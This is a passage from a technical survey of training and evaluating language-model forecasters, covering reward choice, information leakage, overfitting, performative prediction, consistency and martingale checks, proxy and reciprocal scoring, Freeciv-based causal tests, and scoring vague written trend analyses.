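The two rewards differed more consistently when a statistical model split each improvement into bias, information and noise. Bias means probabilities that are too high or too low on average, and noise means random scatter. In the original runs, the Brier reward gained more from added information (3.7% of the untrained model's score, against 1.3%), while the logarithmic reward gained more from reduced noise (2.6% against 0.4%). The repeated runs showed the same pattern. Averaging many forecasts removes noise, so someone who does that might prefer the Brier reward, while someone who acts on single forecasts might prefer the logarithmic one.

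Reduced bias gave the largest gain with both rewards, about 6%. Platt scaling can also correct a consistent bias, with very little computation. The study doesn't compare retraining with recalibration, so it can't show how much of the improvement required retraining.

### Training questions that reveal later answers

Retraining can leak future information even when the model answers each question without access to later news. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" The election result reveals the winner of one primary, so training rewards the model for remembering that result.

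Paleka and colleagues argue that sorting the questions by date, which seems to fix this, teaches the model to forecast only over short horizons. Suppose a question asked in January resolves in June. If the developer sorts by resolution date, the model has already trained on outcomes up to May when it reaches this question, so it has to forecast only a few weeks ahead instead of five months. If the developer sorts by as-of date, the model learns the June outcome before it practises on questions asked in February.

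A clean solution is for the model to make all its forecasts for a period before it trains on any outcome from that period. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with live questions in *FutureWorld*. Their system stores each evening's forecasts, collects the outcomes a day later and only then updates the model. They report that three open models improved over successive rounds. But with six-month questions, the developer would have to wait six months for each update.

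There is little evidence on how much the order of training questions matters, and it is contradictory. In their 2025 reinforcement learning study, Turtel and colleagues went through the questions once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues made five passes in shuffled order, and their model still improved on later questions. They also found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training. Neither study gives figures comparing the two orders. Paleka and colleagues have so far only proposed penalizing a model for memorizing events.

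The same leak can affect the final test. The 2025 study guarded against it by starting the test period after the last training question resolved. In *Future-as-Label*, training questions had as-of dates up to January 30, 2025 and horizons of up to several weeks, but the test began on February 1. The model may therefore have trained on some outcomes from February. A gap between the last as-of date and the start of the test at least as long as the longest training horizon would rule this out.

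### Rewarding memory and hints

Leakage does more harm in training than in a back-test, where it inflates the score. During training, it rewards the model for finding the leaked answer, a habit that is useless on real future questions.

Chandak and colleagues measured how hints in the wording of questions affect training. More than 40% of the questions their pipeline had selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid it. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. Training on the same number of questions with the hints removed made it better, and training on only 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters improved it further.

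Nobody has similarly measured the damage from outcomes that the model already remembers. Chandak and colleagues trained on events from January 2024 onwards, although Qwen3 has no published cutoff and usually gives its own as October 2023 or June 2024. They considered this acceptable for training because the model mostly treated events of 2024 as the future. Afifi and colleagues took the safer course of using only questions with as-of dates after the base model's release. The randomly labelled copies in the 2025 preference study are another useful check because they show how much a model gains just from reading the training material.

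### Choosing the best of many variants

The winner's curse also affects a developer who tries many rewards, prompts and random seeds on one back-test. In the scoring-rule study, three runs with the Brier reward that differed only in their seed had Brier scores ranging from 0.1635 to 0.1682. Picking the best run would have improved the reported score by 0.0027 over the average of the three, as much as many real changes to a method achieve.

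David Bailey and colleagues studied this problem for financial strategies in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*. They split the data in half many times, pick the best variant on one half, and count how often it falls below the median of all variants on the other. If that happens about half the time, the selection is no better than picking at random. Forecasting researchers could apply the same test to language models, but none of the training studies covered here does so.

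The usual safeguard is a final test set that nobody looks at during development. Chandak and colleagues made their design choices on 207 other questions and used the test set only at the end. But those other questions were about July 2025, in the middle of the test period, so a choice that happened to suit that summer's events could have raised scores on both sets. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own as-of date, so that one election or crisis can't determine every result.

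### Quick questions crowd out slow ones

A retraining loop gets most of its feedback from questions that resolve soon. If a developer asks ten one-day questions and ten 90-day questions every day, then after 100 days about 990 of the one-day questions will have resolved but only about 100 of the 90-day questions, so more than 90% of the feedback will be on next-day forecasts. FutureWorld, by Han and colleagues, is an extreme case. It balances its questions by subject but trains only on those expected to resolve the following day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F.

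Some questions with distant deadlines can resolve early only as Yes. Training on them as they resolve would also teach the model to forecast too high, so the developer should wait for their deadlines, as in a live test.

Developers can give each horizon a fixed share of every training batch and report test scores by horizon. This is sensible, but the studies here don't test whether it works. Developers can also avoid waiting for questions to resolve by training on market prices instead of outcomes. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small Qwen models to match the current Polymarket price on 512 heavily traded questions. The trained models beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both had the same short summaries of the evidence. A price is available at once and is less noisy than a single outcome, but a model trained this way also learns the market's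 mistakes, because training doesn't reward it for disagreeing with the market when the market is wrong.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Every method described so far assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases where it does. For example, if a widely trusted forecaster says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely.

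Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 20% plus half the probability the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the chance becomes 60%. Retraining on many such cases would lower the next forecast to 60%, which lowers the chance to 50%, and so on until both settle at 40%. The forecaster is then perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts have doubled the risk from 20% to 40%, and its calibration record does not show this. If outcomes respond strongly enough to forecasts, retraining may never settle.

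Proper scoring rules also no longer guarantee that an accurate forecast gets the best expected score. At 40%, the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster published 0%, the chance of failure would fall to 20% and the expected score would improve to 0.20, although the forecast would be wrong. GRPO doesn't directly reward a forecast for changing the outcome, because it grades all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome. But a developer who compares published versions of a model by their live scores would pick the version that forecasts 0%.

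Forecasts can also affect the market prices used to train or grade a forecaster. If a model's users trade on its forecasts, the price moves towards the forecast, and the model looks more accurate than it is. Goel and colleagues ran a related experiment with three copies of a DeepSeek model that could see the average of their forecasts. The copies moved closer together over time, even though their score rewarded them for adding something different from the average, while copies that ran separately moved further apart. Agreement between such forecasters, or with a market they trade in, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

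Training on past questions avoids the risk that forecasts influence the outcomes they predict, since those outcomes are already settled. When training on live questions, the developer can record the market price before publishing a forecast, and keep a random share of forecasts private until the questions resolve. If events turn out differently when the forecasts are public, the forecasts are probably influencing them. None of the training studies here tried these safeguards, so the case for them is only theoretical.

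## Checks that need no outcome

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until then, or ever score a forecast of a policy's effects if no government adopts the policy. A tester can still check whether the forecaster contradicts itself, whether it revises its forecasts sensibly, and how its forecasts compare with people's. These checks can expose a bad forecaster, but passing them doesn't prove that a forecaster is good.

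### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. If it bets at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.10 to get back $1.00. The seller of the tickets makes 10 cents whatever happens, which traders call arbitrage.

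*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing AI systems for such contradictions when nobody knows the right answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. GPT-4 failed some very simple checks. When asked about sporting records in successive years, it sometimes forecast that a record would get worse, which is impossible.

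A forecaster can contradict itself and still be very good. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but in one case it changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by 69 percentage points. Such large errors were rare in random positions, but a targeted search found up to nine times more.

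Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten checks and a common measure of how badly a forecaster fails them. A simple bet at fixed prices treats every 10-point gap alike. In their measure, the forecaster's probabilities are instead the opening prices in an automated market, where each price moves as a trader buys or sells. A trader who moves an event's price from F to p earns

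log p − log F if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it doesn't.

The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For the forecaster that said 60% and 50%, the trader can guarantee at most 0.01, by moving the prices to about 55% and 45%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. If a forecaster said 89% and 1%, the total would also be 10 points away from 100%, but the violation would be about 0.057, because this measure, like the logarithmic score, penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%.

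To find out whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, they tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles, and all had resolved after the models' training cutoffs. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A high positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

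| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than either, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
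| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
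| All checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks on chains of conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with Brier scores on both sets of questions, while several others showed little or no correlation. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are generally better at both consistency and forecasting. The models' error rates on the academic test MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, only a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all the checks together. A second measure of inconsistency, which counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from a consistent one, had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. With only 16 forecasters to compare, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.85.

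By the rules in the table, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, and fails only "but" and the two conditional checks. Those three had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, so a tester with time for only a few checks should choose ones that a constant answer fails. Even a forecaster that passes all ten may be wrong about everything, because the laws of probability only rule out contradictions. For example, a forecaster that is certain one party will win every election can be consistent.

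Making a forecaster more consistent also doesn't make it much more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a forecaster that prompted GPT-4o mini with related questions and replaced its answers with the trader's corrected prices. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on others, and its Brier score didn't reliably improve. This is probably because the correction adds no information about the event. In the opening example, changing 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% improves the two Brier scores by a total of only 0.005, whatever happens.

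These checks are most useful for finding faults in long-range forecasts, which can't yet be checked any other way. The same researchers published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks on questions that had already resolved. Random variation between runs probably caused some of those failures, so a tester should average several answers to each question before looking for contradictions.

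### Asking about success and failure

The size of a contradiction doesn't show its direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 uncertain situations, once about a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and once about the corresponding bad one. They then calculated

skew = stated chance of success − (100 − stated chance of failure).

A consistent model scores zero. Fourteen models had a positive average skew, from 4 to 17 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative average skew, of −5 and −8 points. When the description of the situation included the actual success rate, all the models repeated it and the skew disappeared.

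Cho and Koshiyama calculate skew by adding a model's stated chances of success and failure and subtracting 100. They call a positive skew optimism, but swapping the two chances leaves the skew unchanged. A model that gives 45% to success and 70% to failure isn't optimistic, yet its skew is +15, the same as if the two figures were reversed. GPT-5.4-mini, with a skew of +13, gave success an average of about 57% and failure about 56%. A safer conclusion is that most models overrate whichever outcome the question mentions.

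This matters to users because they usually ask only one of the two questions. Asking both and averaging the answers helps. If a model gives 70% to success and 45% to failure, the second answer implies a 55% chance of success, so the average is 62.5%. Warning the model is less effective. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, the effect was only about a third as large as the model's skew.

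Another check increased the evidence for an outcome in steps. The probability a model gave that outcome should have risen at each step, or at least never fallen, but five models broke this rule in 27% to 47% of tests.

### How an honest forecast changes

If a forecaster says 40% today but expects to say 50% next week, it already has a reason to say 50%. A forecaster may expect its forecast to change, but today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities it might give next week. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

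Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this into a test that needs only a record of someone's forecasts. They measure how much a forecast moves by adding up its squared changes, and how uncertain it is by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For an honest forecaster with a correct understanding of the evidence, the expected movement between any two dates equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If a forecast changes from p to p′, the difference between the two is

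movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

Since p′ is equal to p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

For example, a forecast that two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%, so its initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
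| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four results are equally likely, and their average movement is 0.1875. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.1875 at the start to zero at the end, when the forecaster is certain.

By contrast, someone might put the Republicans' chance of winning an election at 35%, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. The movement is 0.036 + 0.058 + 0.116 = 0.209. The uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246, so the forecaster has changed their mind a lot without becoming any surer. This could still be bad luck, since real evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin therefore pool many questions, and suggest a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual significance test. If a typical question has ten revisions of 5 points each, that takes about 120 questions.

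Too much movement means forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%. The forecaster may be overreacting to each piece of news or forgetting what it already knew. Too little movement suggests it underreacts to news or interprets everything as support for its first opinion. In records from over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess once researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) suggests sorting revisions by the time left until the outcome, to see whether the excess comes from early or late news.

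Random variation in a language model's answers can look like overreaction. If each answer varies around the model's real estimate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the noise adds an average of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement at each revision. Over 40 revisions it adds 0.2, while the expected total movement for a question that starts at 50% is only 0.25. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, also checks how noise distorts the result for a simulated rational agent. Averaging several runs at each date reduces the noise, but the noise is a real fault for someone who acts on single answers, and the measurement should then include it.

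There is an easy way to pass this test, as there is with the consistency checks. A forecaster that never revises its forecasts passes because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero. One that ignores an important report also passes, because its forecasts match those of a forecaster that never saw it. The test also cannot detect mistakes in a revision that starts from exactly 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero.

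### Do language models revise too much or too little?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable revisions while a model was reasoning about a question. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought the outcome was. The researchers then fitted a line to the revisions:

revision = M × earlier belief + constant.

An honest forecaster has an M of zero. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern that He and colleagues call entrenchment.

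With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037. At that value, if a model starts at 75% on one question and 25% on another, its next revision will be about two points higher on the first. The effect is small, but it can build up over many steps. M was larger, at 0.103, on questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, M was never significantly different from zero.

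The models were slightly more accurate than a constant forecast of 50% where the score M was close to zero, and less accurate than that where M was around 0.04.

Random noise can't explain a positive M. If noise makes the first estimate too high, the next one will usually be lower, which pushes M down. But the way GPT-4o read the reasoning might explain part of it. Models often begin with cautious remarks and end with a firm conclusion, so GPT-4o may place the opening belief too close to 50%. The models received no new evidence as they reasoned, so the study doesn't show how they respond to news.

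*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested how models revise their forecasts, using 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles. It compared each model's revision after reading an article with the change in the crowd forecast. The models often moved in the right direction but much too little. They were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. They also read only one article each time, while the crowd could respond to everything that had happened between its two forecasts, so some of the apparent underreaction may come from this difference in information.

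*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the opposite error. When Qwen3-32B forecast the next number in a series, it overreacted to the latest number, most of all when changes in the series were short-lived. That test needs the outcomes, since it checks whether forecasts are too high after upward revisions. Models evidently don't always revise too much or always too little, so an operator has to test them on the kind of question they will answer.

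### Scoring against other forecasts

When there is no outcome, a tester can use someone else's forecast in its place, as Yuan and colleagues did with the crowd. This is called proxy scoring. If z is the other forecast, the average penalty for reporting p is

average of (p − z)² = (p − average of z)² + variance of z.

The forecaster does best by reporting the average it expects for z. This matches its honest belief only if it expects the proxy to be unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average given everything the forecaster knows. A forecaster that has noticed something the crowd has missed will therefore lose points if it reports its honest belief.

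A later forecast from the same crowd is often a better proxy for the outcome than today's. If a market's prices satisfy the martingale condition, the price a year from now will on average equal the best estimate anyone can make with today's information. Someone could then score a forecast about 2035 against next year's price, and a forecaster that had spotted an overlooked fact would score better once the price reflected it. This method doesn't help if the price never reflects that fact.

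Surrogate scoring, which Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed, allows the stand-in to be wrong as long as the tester knows how often. Suppose a reference source says Yes or No and is wrong 20% of the time in either direction. The tester adjusts the Brier score so that the errors cancel out on average. For a forecast of 70%, the adjusted score is −0.043 if the source says Yes and 0.623 if it says No. When the true answer is Yes, the average is

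0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09,

which is exactly what the forecast would have scored against the truth. For this to work, the source's errors must be independent of the forecaster's once the true answer is given. The tester also has to know the error rates or estimate them, usually from how often several sources agree on many similar questions.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, scores answers without a reference source. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 40% say Yes but the average prediction was 30%, each Yes earns log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, while each No loses 0.15. People also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, because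 they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. It needs a large group whose members share the same starting assumptions and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Even then, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are also honest.

Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that will never resolve. They divide forecasters into groups that can't communicate, and score each forecaster on how close their estimate is to another group's median. Forecasters must believe that the other group is trying to find the truth, so that their honest estimate is also their best guess at that group's median. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the evidence and classes the method as a kind of proxy scoring. In a randomized experiment, people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources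 as people scored on real outcomes, and were less accurate, but not by a statistically significant amount. However, according to the review, the experiment's design was closer to ordinary proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. A second study used reciprocal scoring on a question with no observable answer, so it shows how to apply the method but not whether the answers were right.

All these methods are weaker when the forecasters are language models. Suppose an event has a 40% chance, but ten models trained on similar text all forecast 65%. Reciprocal scoring gives each of them a perfect score and gives a better forecaster, which forecasts 40%, a penalty of 0.0625. Surrogate scoring fails similarly, because frequent agreement makes the estimated error rates too low. Under the truth serum, copies of one model would all give the same answer and correctly predict that the others would too,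 so each would score zero for its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Adding more models helps little if they share errors. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. For the average of ten models, the standard deviation would fall to about 5 points if their errors were independent, but only to about 13 if the errors had a correlation of 0.7. OptimismBench found that 14 of its 16 models, from many different companies, shared the error of overrating the outcome they were asked about. Human forecasts are a better reference if people made them without AI and the model hasn't seen them. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could copy forecasts it has seen.

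### Conditional and causal forecasts

People often want a forecast to help them choose between two actions, but they will only see the result of the one they take. The usual approach is to ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander explains why this doesn't tell people whether a Democratic win would cause a recession, which is what most of them want to know. Voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president. A Democratic win would then raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a recession without causing one.

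Here is an invented example in which the election has no effect at all on the economy:

| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Democrats win | Recession afterwards, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win with a weak economy in 40% of cases and with a strong one in 20%. The chance of a recession given a Democratic win is therefore (0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%) / 0.6 = 47%. Given a Republican win, the same calculation gives 30%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the 17-point gap between them is not the effect of voting for Democrats.

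Splitting the forecast by the state of the economy removes the gap, because within each row the chance of a recession is the same whoever wins. According to Alexander, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest doing this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people about but feasible with an AI forecaster. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also requires someone to think of every important common cause and leave out anything the election itself would change.

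FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* instead restricts the question. It treats a forecast as causal when one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, and the decision is both soon and hard to reverse. Under these conditions, the choice adds little to what the forecaster already knows about the world, so the conditional and causal answers should be close. FutureSearch calls its forecaster empirically validated, but it sells the product, and nobody can observe the result of the rejected option.

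Models may not be good at even the simpler conditional questions. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on them around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and a new benchmark within months.

### Games that can be replayed

In a computer game, a tester can see what happens both with and without a change by loading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled nations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the first version of this test.

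The forecaster gets a report on a game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of figures and several maps. It then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program plays the game to the end and scores the answers at once. There are three ways to ask:

- An ordinary forecast asks what will happen in the game as it stands.
- A conditional forecast asks how likely one event is in games where another has happened. Scoring it takes a large collection of games, which the first version doesn't include.
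- A causal forecast asks what will happen after the tester edits the saved game. So far the researchers have tried switching a nation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold.

On 4,655 yes-or-no questions about the game, nine models had average Brier scores from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weaker models did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they could read the reports, but their scores worsened from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270. In a related analysis, a model was also overconfident about rare outcomes. For each nation's treasury, it gave a level that it said the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, and at the longest horizons about half of the treasuries fell below that level.

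The causal results are only a demonstration. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 when the question mentioned no change to the game, 0.165 when it mentioned a change that made no difference, and 0.360 when it mentioned the switch to a republic, so the conditional wording alone didn't cause the higher score. All 4,655 questions come from 11 games, which makes the scores much less certain than they would be if the questions were independent.

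The researchers also propose continuing each saved game many times with different random numbers and scoring the forecast against how often the event happens. If the true chance is 30%, 100 games would measure it with a standard error of 4.6 points, whereas a real event gives only one Yes or No. A tester would need about 1,300 games with a change and 1,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on that chance.

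Success at forecasting Freeciv matters for real decisions only if the same forecasters also do well outside the game. There is some evidence that they do on ordinary questions. Across 30 models, Brier scores in the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, though with so few models the true figure could be between about 0.1 and 0.7. Nobody has made this comparison for conditional or causal questions. Alexander argues that even if the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between a model's ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar there and in the game. That is plausible but untested, and Lee and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Freeciv has fixed rules, its nations follow simple programs, and the forecaster gets a tidy report. In the real world, people adapt, and evidence is scattered and incomplete.

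Testing whether the skill transfers would require real cases where the right answer becomes known. For conditional forecasts, these are questions whose condition was later met. For causal forecasts, the closest equivalent is a randomized trial, which gives a treatment to one of two similar groups. Forecasters could predict the effects in trials whose results aren't out yet, and the tester could check whether those who understood the effects of changes in Freeciv also predicted these effects best. Even a good result would apply most directly to questions that a trial could settle, and less to wars, elections or new technologies, because nobody can repeat those.

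## Turning written trend analyses into claims that can be scored

The checks described so far all start from a question and a probability. People who ask a language model where a market or technology is heading usually get several paragraphs instead, with sentences such as "heat pump adoption will likely keep accelerating". Nobody can score that sentence as it stands, because it lacks:

- a measure, such as the share of homes with a heat pump or the number sold each year
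- a threshold for what counts as accelerating
- a date
- a source that will settle the matter, such as a national housing survey
- a probability, since readers attach very different numbers to "likely"

A tester has to supply all five, and each choice can change the score.

### From a sentence to a question

The conversion takes seven steps:

1. Split the text into claims, each about one thing.
2. Set aside descriptions of the past or present, and truisms that could hardly turn out false.
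3. Rewrite each remaining forecast as a question with a resolution rule, without knowing the outcome.
4. Give each question the probability that the wording implies.
5. After the deadline, have someone who hasn't read the text settle the questions.
6. Compare the score with that of a simple baseline, such as "the trend continues".
7. List important developments that the text didn't mention.

Suppose a language model wrote this in January 2026: "Heat pumps now warm 15% of homes. Adoption will likely keep accelerating as prices fall, and government policy will remain important." The first sentence describes the present, and the claim about policy could hardly turn out false. That leaves two forecasts to score, that adoption will keep accelerating and that prices will fall. Each needs its own question. Even if both come true, that wouldn't show that lower prices caused the acceleration.

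"Accelerating" has at least two reasonable meanings. The share of homes could rise by more percentage points each year, or its percentage growth rate could increase. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| End of year | Share of homes with a heat pump | Gain in points | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10% | | |
| 2024 | 12% | 2 | 20% |
| 2025 | 15% | 3 | 25% |
| 2026 | 18.5% | 3.5 | 23% |

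Measured in points, adoption accelerated in 2026. Measured by its growth rate, it slowed down. Suppose the tester takes "likely" to mean 70%. For the baseline, suppose that in similar countries the gain in points went up in 60% of years and the growth rate in 30%. The Brier scores (lower is better) are then:

| Question | Answer | Text, at 70% | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the share rise by more than 3 points in 2026? | Yes | 0.09 | 0.16 |
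| Will the share grow by more than 25% in 2026? | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The same sentence beats the baseline on one reading and loses badly on the other, so a tester who chose the reading after seeing the 2026 figure could make it look good or bad. In a back-test, a language model that rewrites the claims may also know the outcomes from its training, which could bias its wording, as it does when models write questions from news articles. The simplest safeguard is to write the questions on the day the text appears. If two readings are equally fair, the tester can score and report both.

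The baseline also needs a precise definition. "The trend continues" could mean a rise of another 3 points, to 18%, or of another 25%, to 18.75%. The actual share, 18.5%, lies between the two.

A text that makes only safe claims looks better than it is unless its score is compared with a baseline. For example, it is easy to predict with 97% confidence that a fast-growing technology will grow a little more next year. If ten such claims come true, their Brier score is 0.0009, where 0 is perfect, even though readers learned nothing from them.

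Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, applied most of this procedure to 41 reports by professional intelligence analysts. The reports are secret, so they illustrate the method with a fictional passage, in which analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year. The analysts add that one group might confront another group's militia. The matching question is whether the two groups will have a lethal confrontation before January 1, 2014. To count, a confrontation must kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least 10 on each side, and a major news source must confirm it.

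The analysts never mentioned 100 deaths, so the precise question may not match what they meant. If fighting killed 90 people, the question would resolve as No, though most readers would say the analysts had been right. Stastny and Lehner therefore wrote 71 precise questions and 28 that kept the vague wording of the reports, such as whether "elements of Group 1" would "seek to confront" the militia. Vague questions may have no clear answer, but the administrators resolved all 28.

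### What "likely" means to people

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, learned in 1951 how differently people read words that express probability. His office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official thought the phrase meant much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay he proposed fixed meanings, including about 93% for "almost certain", 75% for "probable" and 30% for "probably not", each with a margin on either side.

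A fixed list works only if writers and readers both follow it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review decades of research on how people use these words and report that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. For example, they took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even when both were equally common. Writers also soften their words out of politeness or to avoid blame, so "might" may reflect the writer's caution more than the event's probability.

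A tester can get around some of this by asking readers what probability a whole document implies for an event. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) did this with 14 documents in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. Nine came from Stratfor, which sells geopolitical analysis, three came from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. The researchers took 237 forecast events from the documents and kept the original wording, however vague. For each event, at least three readers estimated the probability that the source document implied, ignoring their own opinions. Raters who had not seen the documents then researched whether the events had happened.

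Some forecasts were too vague even for this method. One was that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied probability at 70%, 30% and 50%. Two raters later disagreed about whether the event had happened, so the forecast received no score.

When both raters gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. This gives a rough idea of how reliable they were. If each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

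a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79, so a is about 0.88.

When both raters agree, their answer is then right about 98% of the time, compared with 88% for an answer from a single rater. Lehner and colleagues accepted a single rater's answer when the other didn't know, so some of their outcomes are probably wrong.

Lehner and colleagues determined the outcomes of 187 of the 237 events, and 61% of those 187 had happened. The average implied probability was 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't, so the forecasts separated the two only moderately well. Calibration was better. When the researchers grouped forecasts by probability, the share of events that happened differed from the forecast by 11 percentage points on average, partly by chance. The average absolute error of 0.356 doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster that always said 75% would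 expect an error of 0.375. The researchers call the error high because always saying 50% gives 0.5.

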